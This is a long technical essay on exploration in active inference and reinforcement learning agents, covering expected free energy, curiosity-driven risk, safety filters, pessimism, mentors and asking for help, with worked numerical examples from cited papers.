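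Four kinds of agent learned in this world. One minimised expected free energy, one sought only preferred observations, one sought only information about the parameters, and one acted at random. After 4,000 steps, Tschantz and colleagues switched learning off and had every agent choose actions by expected free energy, so that any difference in performance came from the learned models. Thirty-six per cent of the agents that had sought only preferred observations made no real progress towards the source, while every other agent made at least some. Extending the learning period to 10,000 steps did not change these results.

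One of the failed models shows how the loop works. It predicted that tumbling was more likely than running to keep the concentration rising, so the agent tumbled even when it was facing the source and never ran often enough to discover the mistake.

When Tschantz and colleagues gave a similarly bad model to an agent that minimised expected free energy, the agent also began by tumbling. Each tumble left it with less to learn about tumbling, so tumbling's score fell while running's stayed the same. After about 900 steps, running had the higher score. The agent tried running, found that it kept the concentration rising, and continued to run.

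The agents that acted at random escaped, as did those that sought information. With two actions and two observations, random behaviour soon covers everything there is to learn. In a larger version of the problem, the agents that sought information learned much more accurate models than the random ones.

The agents that minimised expected free energy learned to find the source in the fewest steps, although their models were less accurate overall than those of the random and purely information-seeking agents. They learned a lot about running towards the source and little else. When Tschantz and colleagues reversed the preferences, the agents learned about running away from it instead. If a designer changes an agent's preferences after training, its model may therefore be least accurate where the new goal depends on it.

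### Learning a map with a dangerous shortcut

*Parameter Learning in Active Inference via Variational Message Passing* (Waldeck, 2026) tests which parts of the objective make an agent explore an unknown model. Nuijten and colleagues' epistemic priors add information-seeking to ordinary free energy, and Waldeck extends them to agents that have to learn how their sensors work or what effects their actions have.

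Programs often keep beliefs about parameters separate from beliefs about states and observations because this makes the counts easy to update. But an imagined observation then cannot change an imagined belief about the parameters, so the parameter information gain is always zero. Waldeck avoids this problem by giving each step of a plan its own copy of the parameter beliefs. Updating one copy does not change the others, so a plan that tries the same unknown move twice has the full information gain counted both times. Replanning after each real move limits this error.

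The experiments compare three main agents. The full agent minimises expected free energy, including the parameter terms. The plain agent minimises free energy with preferences only. The corrected agent also has no information terms but adds a planning correction, which removes a bonus that the plain objective gives to places where every action looks equally good.

In the first maze, the unmapped detour, the agent can reach the goal by a short route or a long one. The short route crosses an icy cell, from which the agent reaches the goal half the time and otherwise slides into a dead end it cannot leave. The long route takes seven moves and is safe, but the agent does not know where six of those moves lead. Waldeck calls these unknown moves doors. The table gives the number of episodes out of 300 in which each agent reached the goal, averaged over three runs where results varied. The dynamics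 term, which two of the variants lack, adds value to moves whose outcome the agent cannot predict.

| Agent | Doors known | Doors unknown, learning off | Doors unknown, learning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Corrected | 300 | 146 | 146 |
| Plain | 146 | 300 | 158 |
| Full, without dynamics term | 300 | 0 | 298 |
| Full, without parameter information | 300 | 300 | 300 |
| Full, without either | 300 | 146 | 146 |

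The corrected agent takes the safe route whenever it knows the map. When it doesn't know where the doors lead, it treats each one as if it might lead to any of the maze's 20 cells, and so estimates a 26.5 per cent chance of reaching the goal in time. Crossing the ice gives it a 50 per cent chance, so it crosses the ice in all 300 episodes. Because it never tries a door, its model of the doors never changes, and it never learns the map it needs to take the safe route.

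The plain agent enters the ice for a different reason. It does so even when it knows the whole map, so more information would not help. In the dead end all four moves have the same result, so the agent has no reason to prefer one, and the plain objective gives it a bonus of ln 4 for this. A step there should carry a penalty of 4 nats for missing the goal, but the bonus lowers the penalty to about 2.6, which makes the gamble look less dangerous than it is. The planning correction cancels the bonus, and with the map known it raises the goal rate from 146 to 300.

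Learning even made the plain agent's behaviour worse. For the first 25 episodes it followed the safe route, because the unknown doors gave it the same bonus. Once it had learned where the doors led, the bonus disappeared and it gambled on the ice for the remaining 275 episodes.

The full agent without the dynamics term fails in the opposite way when learning is off. It keeps returning to the first door and never reaches the goal. Each visit should leave less to learn, but the counts are frozen, so the credit for trying the door never falls. Turning learning on fixes this, and the agent reaches the goal in 298 episodes. Restoring the dynamics term also gives a perfect score, but only because, in every cell on this layout's detour, the least predictable move happens to be the next step towards the goal. The plain agent reaches the goal in 300 episodes with learning off for the same reason.

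The last three rows show that either the dynamics term or the parameter-information term is enough to get the agent through the doors in this maze. With neither, it gambles like the corrected agent. The parameter-information term is the better guide because its credit falls as the agent learns, whereas the dynamics term also rewards inherently unpredictable moves.

A harder version of the maze exposes that weakness. The agent does not know the result of any of the four moves from each of the six cells on the detour, so it faces 24 unknown moves instead of six, and most of them lead nowhere useful. The full agent reached the goal in only 35 of 200 episodes. Without the dynamics term it succeeded in 159, which suggests that the term was drawing it into moves off the route. The corrected agent averaged about 98, again without learning anything about the doors. A perfect score in the original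 maze is therefore weak evidence that the full objective explores well in general.

### When ignorance looks like noise

In Waldeck's second maze, the agent knows where its moves lead but has to learn what it will observe in each cell. The direct route to the goal takes four moves, but it passes through a cell where the agent may drift sideways and then through fog, where five cells give indistinguishable readings. Another route, along the top row, takes all eight available moves, but the agent can always tell where it is.

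An agent that knows this should take the longer route, and the full agent did so in all 30 runs when Waldeck gave it the correct sensor model. The corrected agent went into the fog and reached the goal in 18 runs. Its objective does not depend on how clear the readings will be, so better knowledge of the sensors could not change its route.

When the agents had to learn the sensor model over 100 episodes, the full agent reached the goal 95.8 times on average, the corrected agent 81.4 times, the plain agent 47.4 times and a random agent once. At first the full agent went into the fog too, because every cell was equally new to it. After about 30 episodes it had learned which readings were ambiguous, and it then went around the fog and reached the goal every time.

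Removing the parameter information gain had a much larger effect here than in the first maze. The agent spent all 500 of its episodes, 100 in each of five runs, bumping into the wall beside the start. Before it has learned anything, the agent expects 25 equally likely readings in each cell. This gives every unvisited cell an ambiguity of ln 25, or 3.2 nats, compared with a preference of 4 for the goal. Without the parameter information gain, the objective penalises ambiguity but doesn't credit the agent for reducing it, so the agent stays where it already knows what it will see.

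In the T-maze example with starting counts of one, the average model gives the cue an ambiguity of 0.693 nats, as if the cue were pure noise. The agent expects only 0.500 nats of noise to remain after it has learned how reliable the cue is. The other 0.193 nats comes from its current uncertainty about that reliability, and equals the parameter information gain. An agent that scores its options by risk and ambiguity alone treats the whole amount as noise. If a designer moves such an agent from a maze with a known model to one where it must learn its sensor model, the designer has to add the parameter information gain to the scoring, or the agent may avoid every cue it has not yet learned to read.

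Waldeck lists further conditions for the full agent's advantage. The agent must be able to survive its exploration, and the best route must change once the agent knows the model. When only one path leads to the goal and time is short, an optimistic agent that heads straight for the goal does better than the full agent.

### The pull of an untried policy

The shape of the preference prior can also encourage exploration, even though it is unrelated to information gain. Torresan and colleagues compared hard preferences, which put almost all the probability on one state, with soft preferences, which spread it according to distance from the goal. They also tried goal shaping, in which the designer gives the agent a separate target for every step.

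The agents had to cross a three-by-three grid from one corner to the opposite corner without knowing what their actions did. Of the 256 possible four-move policies, six reached the goal. Ten agents of each type learned over 200 episodes. With hard preferences and goal shaping, all ten reached the goal in every episode from the eighth onwards. Without shaping, performance improved, dropped sharply around episode 50 and then recovered, but the agents succeeded less reliably than with shaping. In most later episodes, at least 60 per cent of them reached the goal.

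The cause is the risk term, which these agents measure over states. An agent that has rarely tried a policy doesn't know where it leads, so it spreads its prediction over many states. When the agent has a sharp preference, a spread-out prediction gives a lower risk than a confident prediction of the wrong state.

Suppose the preference prior gives the goal a probability of 0.92 and each of the other eight cells 0.01. A step has a risk of 4.61 if it is certain to end in a wrong cell, 0.08 if it is certain to end at the goal, and 1.91 if the agent considers all nine cells equally likely. A familiar route that passes through three wrong cells before reaching the goal has a total risk of 13.90. An untried policy of four steps, with all nine cells considered equally likely at each step, has a total of only 7.62, so the agent ranks it above the route that it knows will succeed.

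Most of that advantage comes from uncertainty. Each completely unpredictable step lowers the risk by ln 9, or 2.20 nats. Without this reduction, the untried policy would score 16.41 and the familiar route would score better. The dynamics term in Waldeck's agent rewards unpredictable moves in the same way, so it can lead an agent through an unknown door or a useless one.

Goal shaping removes the problem because each step of the familiar route then matches its target, and the route's total risk falls to 0.33. However, the agent learns little about the grid beyond that route, so it may cope badly if something blocks it. Torresan and colleagues also suggest limiting the effect with softer preferences. But without shaping, their soft-preference agents did only marginally better than the hard-preference ones, and the credit of ln 9 does not depend on the preferences.

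This pull, which Torresan and colleagues describe as an implicit epistemic drive, can help an agent escape a bad bootstrap. A designer who sees an agent trying new policies therefore cannot assume that the information terms are responsible. Removing those terms would leave this source of exploration in place, and changing the preferences could accidentally strengthen or weaken it.

### Planning to learn

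The agents above assign value to learning, but most do not work out how a better model would change their later choices. *Sophisticated Learning* (Hodson, Grimbly and colleagues, 2023) adds this calculation to the closed-loop search of *Sophisticated Inference*. In each imagined future, the agent updates its counts as well as its beliefs about hidden states, and uses the updated model to plan the moves that follow. It also revises its beliefs about earlier states using later observations.

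Hodson and colleagues tested the method in a ten-by-ten grid with food, water and a place to sleep. The locations of all three depend on the season, which the agent can observe only from a hill that serves as the cue. The season has a 5 per cent chance of changing at each step. The agent's model includes this probability, but the agent has to learn where each resource is in each season. It dies if it goes too long without any one of them, with limits between 20 and 25 steps, and it keeps what it has learned for the next trial.

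The agent's second reason to visit the hill is to interpret what it has already found. If it finds food without knowing the season, it cannot tell which season's map to add the food to. Climbing the hill afterwards lets it work out what the season probably was when it found the food. Agents using Sophisticated Learning often went to the hill after a discovery for this purpose. A planner that values the cue only as a guide to its next move would miss this use.

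At trial 40, agents using Sophisticated Learning survived for an average of 40.8 steps, compared with 37.7 for agents using Sophisticated Inference. Agents using Bayes-adaptive reinforcement learning, which also simulate updates to their model but seek only reward, survived for 30.3. Adding a standard exploration bonus to these reward-seeking agents reduced their average to 27.6, because the bonus sent them to any place they had rarely visited, whether or not it was informative. The two active inference methods eventually reached about the same level, but Sophisticated Learning reached it 40 per cent sooner.

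The early advantage over Sophisticated Inference is about 8 per cent, in an environment that Hodson and colleagues designed to suit the new method. The method adds both imagined learning and looking back, so the comparison does not show how much each contributed.

Going to the hill also takes time the agent could spend finding food. In the first few trials, the reward-seeking agents survived longest because the others spent more time at the hill. The reward-seeking agents also did better than Sophisticated Inference when Hodson and colleagues gave both the complete map, because extra trips to the hill then brought little benefit. Agents with stronger preferences visited the hill less. In tests where the agents knew the resource locations but not how the seasons changed, those with strong preferences ignored the hill at first and checked the places where they expected to find food. Longer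 survival limits had a similar effect, because a wrong guess was no longer likely to be fatal.

Some agents that planned to learn still reinforced their early mistakes. They misjudged which season a resource belonged to, and their counts for the wrong answer grew. They then went to a place where the resource was missing and often died before they could correct the model. In one example, an agent's map for a season became less accurate over time even though the agent was seeking information, because it interpreted what it found using a model that was already wrong.

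### Policies trained by reward

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may have no explicit model to correct. Training adjusts the policy directly, usually using a learned estimate of future reward or cost. A bias in that estimate can steer training away from a good policy even if the agent has tried it.

Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, works out one such case exactly. The agent has to keep a fluctuating quantity close to zero without using too much force. It observes this quantity, but not a second one that continually disturbs the first. Its policy is to push back in proportion to what it observes, and training has to find the right strength, or gain, for that push.

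The best policy of this form has a gain of 1.65, and its cost is 10.4 per cent higher than an ideal controller's. The agent's inability to observe the second quantity is therefore a small handicap by itself. But under the average training update, the gain settles at 24.8, where the cost is 35 per cent higher than the best policy's.

The learner has two parts, an actor that holds the policy and a critic that estimates future cost from the current observation. The hidden quantity keeps the observed one fluctuating, but the critic's estimate cannot account for it. As a result, the critic's estimate of cost rises about fifteen times too steeply as the observed quantity moves away from zero, and the actor pushes back much too hard.

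Gözel does not prove that actual training runs settle at this point. In six runs that began at the best policy, the gain rose steadily and reached about 4.8 after 1.2 million steps, far below 24.8. The calculation is stronger evidence for which way training drifts than for where a particular run will end.

The learner can correct this by adding up actual costs over a longer period before relying on the critic's estimate. A setting between 0 and 1, called λ, controls the length of that period. Raising λ to about 0.95 hardly changes the excess cost, but at 0.99 the excess is only 1.5 per cent. The safe value depends on how long the hidden quantity's influence lasts. At λ = 0.97 the excess is 29.6 per cent in the standard problem, but 3.9 per cent when the influence fades twice as fast.

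Gözel then trained neural networks on the same problem, giving some the last 32 observations and others only the latest one. The extra observations made almost no difference, although the 32 together contain enough information to estimate the hidden quantity. At λ = 0.9, the median cost was 0.317 with the extra observations and 0.318 without them. At λ = 0.99, the figures were 0.227 and 0.234, close to the 0.220 of the best policy that uses only the latest observation. The problem has no cue to visit, but the result shows that a trained policy can fail to use information it already has. Giving an agent a memory or placing a cue in its path therefore does not guarantee that it will learn to use either.

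The order in which training finds policies may matter too. In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extend a theory of Bayesian learning to predict that reinforcement learning will move from simple policies that perform poorly to complex ones that perform well. They trained an agent to find cheese that was in the top-left corner in about a third of episodes and anywhere in the grid in the rest. The agent first moved up and left with equal probability, then headed for the top-left region, passing through the cheese if it could, and finally went straight to the cheese wherever it was. Each time performance jumped, so did a mathematical measure of the policy's complexity.

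A policy that always enters the same arm of a T-maze is simpler than one that visits the cue and chooses accordingly. Policies that ignore the cue might therefore appear first in training, and a designer who stopped training too early would be left with one. This is an inference from a grid that had no cue, and Elliott and colleagues did not test it.

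## When getting the information can do harm

In Waldeck's maze, the icy cell and its dead end lay on a route to the goal. A hazard can also lie on the route to the cue, so that the agent risks harm only to get information. An agent that minimises expected free energy (EFE) has no separate rule for this case. It combines harm and information in a single score and goes to the cue if the information outweighs the harm.

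### The price of a risk

Suppose that each visit to the cue in the running example now brings a severe shock with probability p. The log preference for the shock is H nats lower than for no shock, and the agent reads the cue either way. The visit scores

−G(cue) = information gain − pH

With a risk of 1 per cent, the cue scores 0.693 − 0.01H and each arm still scores 0.368, so the one-step agent prefers the cue unless H is above 32.5. The preferences in the mazes described so far are much weaker. If H is 6, the strength of the shock in one of pymdp's mazes, the agent prefers the cue at any risk up to 5.4 per cent. It would read the useless cue described earlier even at a 1 per cent risk of any harm up to 69 nats.

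An agent will risk more harm when it has more to learn. A cue that shows which of 1,000 equally likely chambers holds the reward provides ln 1,000, or 6.9, nats of information. An agent choosing between that cue and staying put will accept a 1 per cent risk of harm to get the information unless the designer scores the harm at more than about 691 nats. The preference prior would then have to make the harm 10³⁰⁰ times less probable than the neutral outcome, which is close to the limit of what ordinary double-precision arithmetic can represent. Many programs also add a tiny constant, such as 10⁻¹⁶, to a probability before taking its logarithm, to avoid the logarithm of zero. This caps every harm at about 37 nats, whatever the designer entered, so a 1 per cent risk can subtract at most 0.37 nats from a score.

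Raising the curiosity coefficient of Li and colleagues makes an agent accept a greater risk of harm for the same information. At a weight of 1,000, which Kouw's constrained agent reached in the corridor task, an agent would accept a 1 per cent risk of any harm below 69,300 nats to gain one bit.

The same accounting also limits the total risk an agent will take for information. Suppose the agent always takes its best-scoring option and can always stay put for a score of zero. If it makes a trip that brings only information, the expected harm can't exceed the information gain. Its total uncertainty is finite, so the probabilities of harm on all such trips add up to at most that uncertainty divided by the harm, H. With 1,000 hypotheses and a harm of 691 nats, the limit is 1 per cent. This limit holds only if the facts stay the same. In the T-maze, the reward's side changes at random, so the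 agent has a new bit to learn in every trial. If it takes a 1 per cent risk each time, it has a 63 per cent chance of at least one shock in 100 trials.

Random choice weakens the ceiling further. If the designer scores the harm at 891 nats, well above the threshold, going to the 1,000-chamber cue scores 2 nats worse than staying. At a precision of 1, an agent with only these two options still goes about 12 per cent of the time, and by its sixth choice it has probably gone at least once. At a precision of 8, it goes about once in nine million choices. The designer therefore has to set the precision together with the penalty for the harm.

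Stronger preferences increase the penalty for harm but don't forbid it. Even the "hard" preferences that Torresan and colleagues tested leave a little probability on every state, so the agent can still accept some harm in exchange for information. A preferred probability of exactly zero does forbid an outcome, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and any policy that might lead to that outcome gets an infinitely bad score. But agents that learn their models usually start every count above zero, so they consider every outcome possible and give all their policies the same infinitely bad score.

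### Harm from not looking

If curiosity can lead an agent into danger, a designer might prefer an agent that avoids information. In *Free Energy Risk Metrics for Systemically Safe AI*, Walters, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) describe a gatekeeper, a separate program that scores an agent's policies against a preference prior the agent can't see and intervenes when the score crosses a risk threshold. Where exploration is unwelcome, as in safety-critical work, they recommend scoring policies by the free energy of the future (FEF), because it favours predictable futures.

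Their experiment doesn't test that recommendation. It simulates 24 vehicles on a road, 12 of which start with an aggressive driving style. Gatekeepers simulate the next ten steps and switch a vehicle to a defensive style when the predicted risk is high. With gatekeepers on all 12 vehicles, the crash record stayed close to that of permanently defensive driving for the first half of the run, and then the two diverged. There were slightly fewer crashes with gatekeepers on four vehicles than with none. Because the gatekeepers could observe everything relevant, Walters and colleagues dropped the information terms, which reduced the score to ordinary expected loss. The results support looking ahead and intervening, but don't show whether information should count for or against a policy.

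The FEF penalises a safety check in the same way as reckless curiosity. Suppose an agent can test a floorboard before crossing it to a reward worth 2. The board is rotten with probability 1 per cent, a fall scores −100, and the test carries a penalty of 0.1. Crossing without testing has an expected reward of 0.98. Testing first, and crossing only if the board is sound, has an expected reward of 1.88, so a closed-loop reward maximiser tests the board.

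A one-step EFE agent crosses without testing. A board that is 99 per cent likely to be sound carries only 0.056 nats of uncertainty, so the test scores −0.044. Crossing scores 1.036, because it also reveals the state of the board. Checking for a rare disaster yields little information gain, however much depends on the result. The information term is so small here that reversing its sign hardly matters. The agent is protected if it plans far enough ahead to see that a bad test result would stop it from crossing.

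The sign does matter when uncertainties are larger. In the running example, reading the cue reveals 0.325 nats more than visiting an arm. Suppose an agent minimises the FEF with preferences in place of the likelihood, plans in a closed loop and has to enter an arm. It would guess rather than read the cue whenever reading it would prevent less than 0.325 nats of expected harm.

Banerjee and Goan (2026) argue in *Breaking the Epistemic Trap* that safety requires an agent to look for information, which is the opposite of what Walters and colleagues recommend. In their example, a robot with a loose wheel drifts off course and can't tell whether it has misjudged its position or its wheels no longer work as expected. It needs to know its position to work out how its wheels are behaving, and the reverse is also true. They propose that the robot stop and make small test movements to find the fault.

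Researchers trained a simulated two-legged robot to walk under normal conditions. They then tested it with some sensors hidden, with changed mechanics (such as a heavier torso or a delayed response to commands), and with both. In one severe case, hidden sensors cut performance by 19 per cent and changed mechanics cut it by 27 per cent. Both together cut it by 77 per cent, more than the 46 per cent from adding the two losses.

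That case isn't typical. Across 120 configurations, the combined loss exceeded the sum of the separate losses by more than 5 per cent of normal performance in only about 13 per cent of cases. This share was about 23 per cent when the robot responded late and 9 per cent when it didn't. The largest excess was 52 per cent of normal performance.

Banerjee and Goan measure how entangled the two uncertainties are by the mutual information between the hidden state and the mechanics, which is how much knowing one would reveal about the other. When this value is high, their proposed agent gives more weight to information about the mechanics and works under a tighter limit on expected harm. The exact value is too hard to compute, so they substitute the sum of the prediction error of five small neural networks trained on normal walking and a term based on the fraction of hidden sensors and the length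 of the delay. The experimenters knew the fraction and the delay because they had set them, but a robot with an undiagnosed fault might not know them. The sum can also be high when the two uncertainties are unrelated.

The experiment shows that ignorance can be dangerous, but it does not show that seeking information removes the danger, because Banerjee and Goan did not test an agent that makes diagnostic movements. They note that their five networks, which stay frozen after training, could not learn from such movements. The design also sets the tightest limit on harm when the robot has the least information, which is when it most needs to experiment. If even the gentlest test movement exceeds the limit, the robot can only stop or limp along.

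Gathering evidence is also not enough if the agent fails to act on it. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) places agents in a version of Wumpus World, a grid with four pits and a monster, any of which ends the episode. A breeze signals a neighbouring pit, and the agent can scan for clearer readings. In two sample layouts, one information-seeking planner scanned, then made almost no progress in the first and walked into the pit beside its starting cell in the second. Another scanned once, early on, then ran out of time in one layout and fell into a pit in the other. These are individual runs, so they don't show how common such failures are.

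### Why an agent that never stops exploring gets trapped

An agent that weighs harm against information will at some point decide that a test isn't worth the risk. Many theorists want a guarantee that an agent will in the end act as well as possible, but an agent with that guarantee can't permanently rule anything out. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, prove that in a dangerous world such an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated.

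The guarantee is called asymptotic optimality. Its strong form requires that, in every environment a computer program could simulate, the agent's expected reward approaches the most that any policy could obtain from the agent's current position. The weak form requires only that the average shortfall disappears. Because the comparison starts from the current position, disasters that have already happened don't count against the agent. An agent at the bottom of a pit where every action yields no reward, for example, counts as optimal.

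The central step of the proof is a lemma called "Try Everything". Suppose an agent keeps passing the mouth of a dark passage. It has entered ten times, found nothing and never enters again. A second world is identical, except that entering an eleventh time brings the maximum reward for ever. The agent's observations are the same in both worlds, so it behaves the same way in both. In the second world it passes up the maximum reward every time it walks by, which violates strong asymptotic optimality. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent must therefore enter the passage infinitely often. The same argument works for any computable course of action in any recognisable situation that keeps recurring.

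The trap then follows from repetition. If some course of action destroys the agent with probability at least ε on each attempt, its chance of surviving k attempts is at most

(1 − ε)^k

If each attempt has a 1 per cent chance (ε) of destroying the agent, its chance of survival is 37 per cent after 100 attempts and 0.004 per cent after 1,000. With unlimited attempts, that chance falls to zero, so the agent is certain to be destroyed unless recognisable opportunities for destruction stop recurring first.

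Cohen and colleagues call an agent in that second situation incapacitated, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its power to become unable to destroy itself. They acknowledge that the word doesn't suit a chess program, which never had the opportunity to do so. It also doesn't suit an agent whose owner has fenced off the pit. The theorem covers that agent too, so it doesn't show that every such agent comes to harm.

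The result rests on two further conditions. First, the agent's guarantee must hold in all computable environments, including the contrived one where the eleventh visit brings reward for ever. The argument would not apply if a designer could exclude such environments in advance. Second, Cohen and colleagues assume that the real environment has no "heaven", a course of action whose value approaches the maximum, because an agent that had found one would have no reason to look for anything better. They add that all existing asymptotically optimal agents try everything even without this assumption.

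The theorem therefore doesn't apply to every curious agent. An EFE agent in a T-maze considers only a few hypotheses and stops exploring once it has settled them. But having a finite amount to learn doesn't by itself protect an agent. The theorem applies to BayesExp and Inq, even though they also have a finite amount of information to gain. When they explore, they maximise information and ignore reward, so expected harm doesn't stop them.

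A Bayes-optimal agent can stop exploring. In an example from Cohen and colleagues, one action always gives a reward of 0.5. The other gives nothing until some unknown time and 1 ever after, but the agent thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that this time will never come. With a discount factor of 0.9, one early try of the second action raises the expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875. But if the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, it becomes 99 per cent sure that the higher reward will never come. Another try would then be worth at most 0.455, less than the 0.5 from the first action, so the agent stops trying. If the higher reward would have started at step 101, the agent misses it permanently, a loss that Cohen and colleagues consider reasonable.

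If an agent can learn which actions are harmful only by trying them, neither caution nor curiosity can guarantee that it avoids harm. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a choice called "Heaven or Hell". One action leads to high reward for ever and the other to low reward for ever, and the agent can't tell beforehand which is which. No learning method can guarantee a good result without a further assumption, such as that the agent can reset, has prior knowledge or can ask someone.

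### Comparing the remedies

The hazard maze makes it easy to compare the drawbacks of the possible safeguards. Suppose each trip to the cue has a 1 per cent chance of ending in an inescapable pit. An agent that guesses an arm gets the reward half the time, while one that survives the trip and reads the cue gets it 90 per cent of the time.

| Safeguard | Chance of a fall per trial | Chance of a reward | What the agent gives up |
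|---|---|---|---|
| None, and the agent reads the cue | 1% | 89% | Nothing |
| Ban on the cue path | 0 | 50% | The whole reading, 0.693 nats |
| Limit of 0.5% on the risk | 0.5% | 70% | The reading in half the trials |
| Pessimism about the untested path | 0 | 50% | The reading, and the chance to learn the true risk |
| Mentor who knows a safe way across | 0 | 90% | Independence, at first |
| Reading from the junction, 80% reliable | 0 | 74% | 0.500 nats |

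Engineers often enforce a ban with a safety filter, which checks each action and replaces any that would take the system out of a safe region. *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025) applies one to an undertrained driving policy. In four traffic scenarios, the policy averaged between 7 and 28.6 collisions without the filter and had none with it. *Neural Integral Control Barrier Functions for Agile Collision Avoidance* (2026) describes a filter that learns the safe region from data. In a racing task, it eliminated all unsafe episodes without lowering the success rate.

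The racing vehicle could finish its task without entering the forbidden region, so the ban did not hinder it. In the hazard maze, however, the forbidden region contains the cue, so a ban would block access to it. A ban is also only as reliable as the knowledge it is based on. The racing filter allows for this by being able to relax its learned safety boundary so that some action is always available, but it never exceeds the motors' limits.

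**Limits on harm.** A limit on the probability of harm lets an agent take some risks, but a preference prior can't express such a limit directly. *Chance-Constrained Active Inference* (van de Laar, Şenöz and colleagues, 2021) adds the limit as a separate constraint, which caps the predicted probability of leaving a safe region. If the agent predicts a 4 per cent chance of leaving and the limit is 1 per cent, the method scales the unsafe part of the prediction down to a quarter, scales the safe part up so that the total stays at 100 per cent, and plans from the corrected prediction. In the paper's simulations, the agent left the safe region about as often as the limit allowed.

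The version of free energy they use has no epistemic term, so the constraint prevents some harm but gives the agent no reason to visit a cue. They note that a designer could add an information term. The limit applies to the harm the agent predicts, so an agent that underestimates the danger will exceed it without any sign of a problem. Small permitted risks also add up, and a limit of 0.5 per cent per trial allows a 39 per cent chance of at least one fall in 100 trials. If harm below the limit carries no penalty, the agent may use up the whole allowance for a trivial gain, so a designer needs both a limit and a penalty.

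**Pessimism.** A pessimistic agent assumes the worst case consistent with its evidence. After 300 crossings without a fall, it could be 95 per cent confident that the risk per crossing is no more than 1 per cent. But if the risk is 1 per cent, an agent attempting 300 crossings has a 95 per cent chance of falling at least once. Pessimism also builds the bad bootstrap into the agent's design, because an agent that has never crossed stays at the junction and never collects the evidence that could change its mind.

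*Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (2026) criticizes an earlier method for treating unfamiliar regions as failures, because this can keep a robot out of safe places. It proposes a filter that adjusts when it takes over based on prediction errors during use. This filter is less restrictive, but it can adjust only after errors have occurred.

Pessimism restricts an agent less when safe places reveal something about their surroundings. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (2026) presents a method that alternates between enlarging the zone it can prove safe and using data from that zone to improve its model. A practical version explored standard control tasks without breaking a safety constraint. The paper proves that the zone only grows and the uncertainty only shrinks until neither can improve. Anything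 still unknown then stays unknown, so if the agent in the hazard maze can learn about the cue path only by walking on it, exploration ends at the junction.

A related rule allows only actions that the agent can probably undo. In the T-maze, it would forbid both arms, including the one with the reward, because the agent can't leave an arm after entering it. The rule is a poor substitute for one that forbids harmful actions, because being irreversible isn't the same as being harmful.

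A mentor can show the agent a safe way to the cue before the agent takes a step. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent, called Mentee, that lets a mentor do all its exploring. The more Mentee expects to learn by handing over control for a while, the more likely it is to do so. Its curiosity therefore determines when it asks for help instead of where it goes. Cohen and colleagues prove that Mentee's rate of asking falls to zero and that it eventually performs at least as well as the mentor.

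Mentee was tested in a ten-by-ten grid with walls, reward dispensers and traps that, once entered, gave a reward of −30 at every later step. The mentor knew where the traps were but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee collected more reward than its mentor and than three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee handed control to the mentor on about 6.7 per cent of steps. The proof doesn't make Mentee completely safe, because Mentee can still generalise badly and enter a trap while pursuing reward on its own.

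An agent can't always ask fewer questions safely. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, prove that, in the worst case, an agent either keeps asking a mentor for help at a steady rate or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. This holds even if the mentor never makes a fatal mistake and advice for one situation carries over to similar ones. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a known class simple enough to learn, the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's own shrinks to zero, and so does its rate of asking.

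Plaut and colleagues (2025) extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. Their agent's average reward shortfall relative to the mentor approaches zero, even though the agent is never reset and some mistakes are irreversible. The guarantee can take a very long time to become useful. If a situation takes n numbers to describe, the bound on the total shortfall over T steps grows roughly as T raised to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers, halving the bound on the average shortfall takes about four million times as many steps. The theorem also applies only when the agent observes its situation directly, so it doesn't cover a maze whose crucial fact is hidden.

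Relying on a mentor takes time, and the mentor passes on only part of what there is to know. If the mentor never visits the cue, an agent that explores only through the mentor has no safe way to learn what the cue shows. Cohen and colleagues also point out that a mentor may avoid a dangerous sequence of actions only because it is unfamiliar. A mentor who doesn't know about the danger can't warn an agent that later decides to try the sequence.

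An agent in the hazard maze could read the cue from the junction. Even if distance makes the reading only 80 per cent reliable, it raises the agent's chance of a reward from 50 to 74 per cent, with no risk of a fall. An ordinary one-step EFE agent would still guess an arm rather than read a cue this unreliable, so the designer would have to use closed-loop planning or make the agent look before it moves.

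Simulations and recorded data can also provide information without exposing the agent to the pit. But they contain only the hazards that someone included or recorded, so an agent that practises in a copy of the maze without the pit will learn that the cue path is safe. Plaut and colleagues make a similar point about laboratory training, where designers can make every error recoverable. They expect a sufficiently general agent to meet unfamiliar situations outside the laboratory, and recommend that it recognise them and ask for help.

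## When the unknown thing is what people want

The mentors in the previous section knew facts about the world, such as where the traps were. People also know the purpose of an agent's errand, and the agent may only be able to learn it from them. For example, the agent in the first section could fetch cheese or water but didn't know which its owner wanted. Its cue was the owner's answer to a question.

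With w as the hidden state for what the owner wants, the agent's score becomes

G(π) = − E[ln C(o | w)] − E[KL(q(w | o, π) ‖ q(w))]

The averages now run over w as well as over the observations. Delivering the item the owner wants has a log preference of +1, and delivering the other item has −1. Asking has a penalty of 0.2 for the interruption, and everything else scores 0. The owner always answers truthfully but doesn't react to a delivery, so the agent can learn only by asking.

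### Asking, guessing and asking too much

If the agent gives probability p to the item it thinks more likely, delivering that item scores 2p − 1. At even odds, delivering scores 0 and asking scores 0.693 − 0.2 = 0.493, so a one-step EFE agent asks. When it is 80 per cent sure, delivering scores 0.6 and asking only 0.3, so it delivers without asking. A closed-loop reward maximiser would still ask, because asking and then delivering the right item scores 0.8.

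The table shows how sure each kind of agent has to be before it stops asking.

| Agent | Stops asking when it is |
|---|---|
| FEF with preferences in place of likelihood, closed-loop | 56% sure |
| EFE, one step | 70% sure |
| Reward only, closed-loop | 90% sure |
| EFE, closed-loop | 97% sure |

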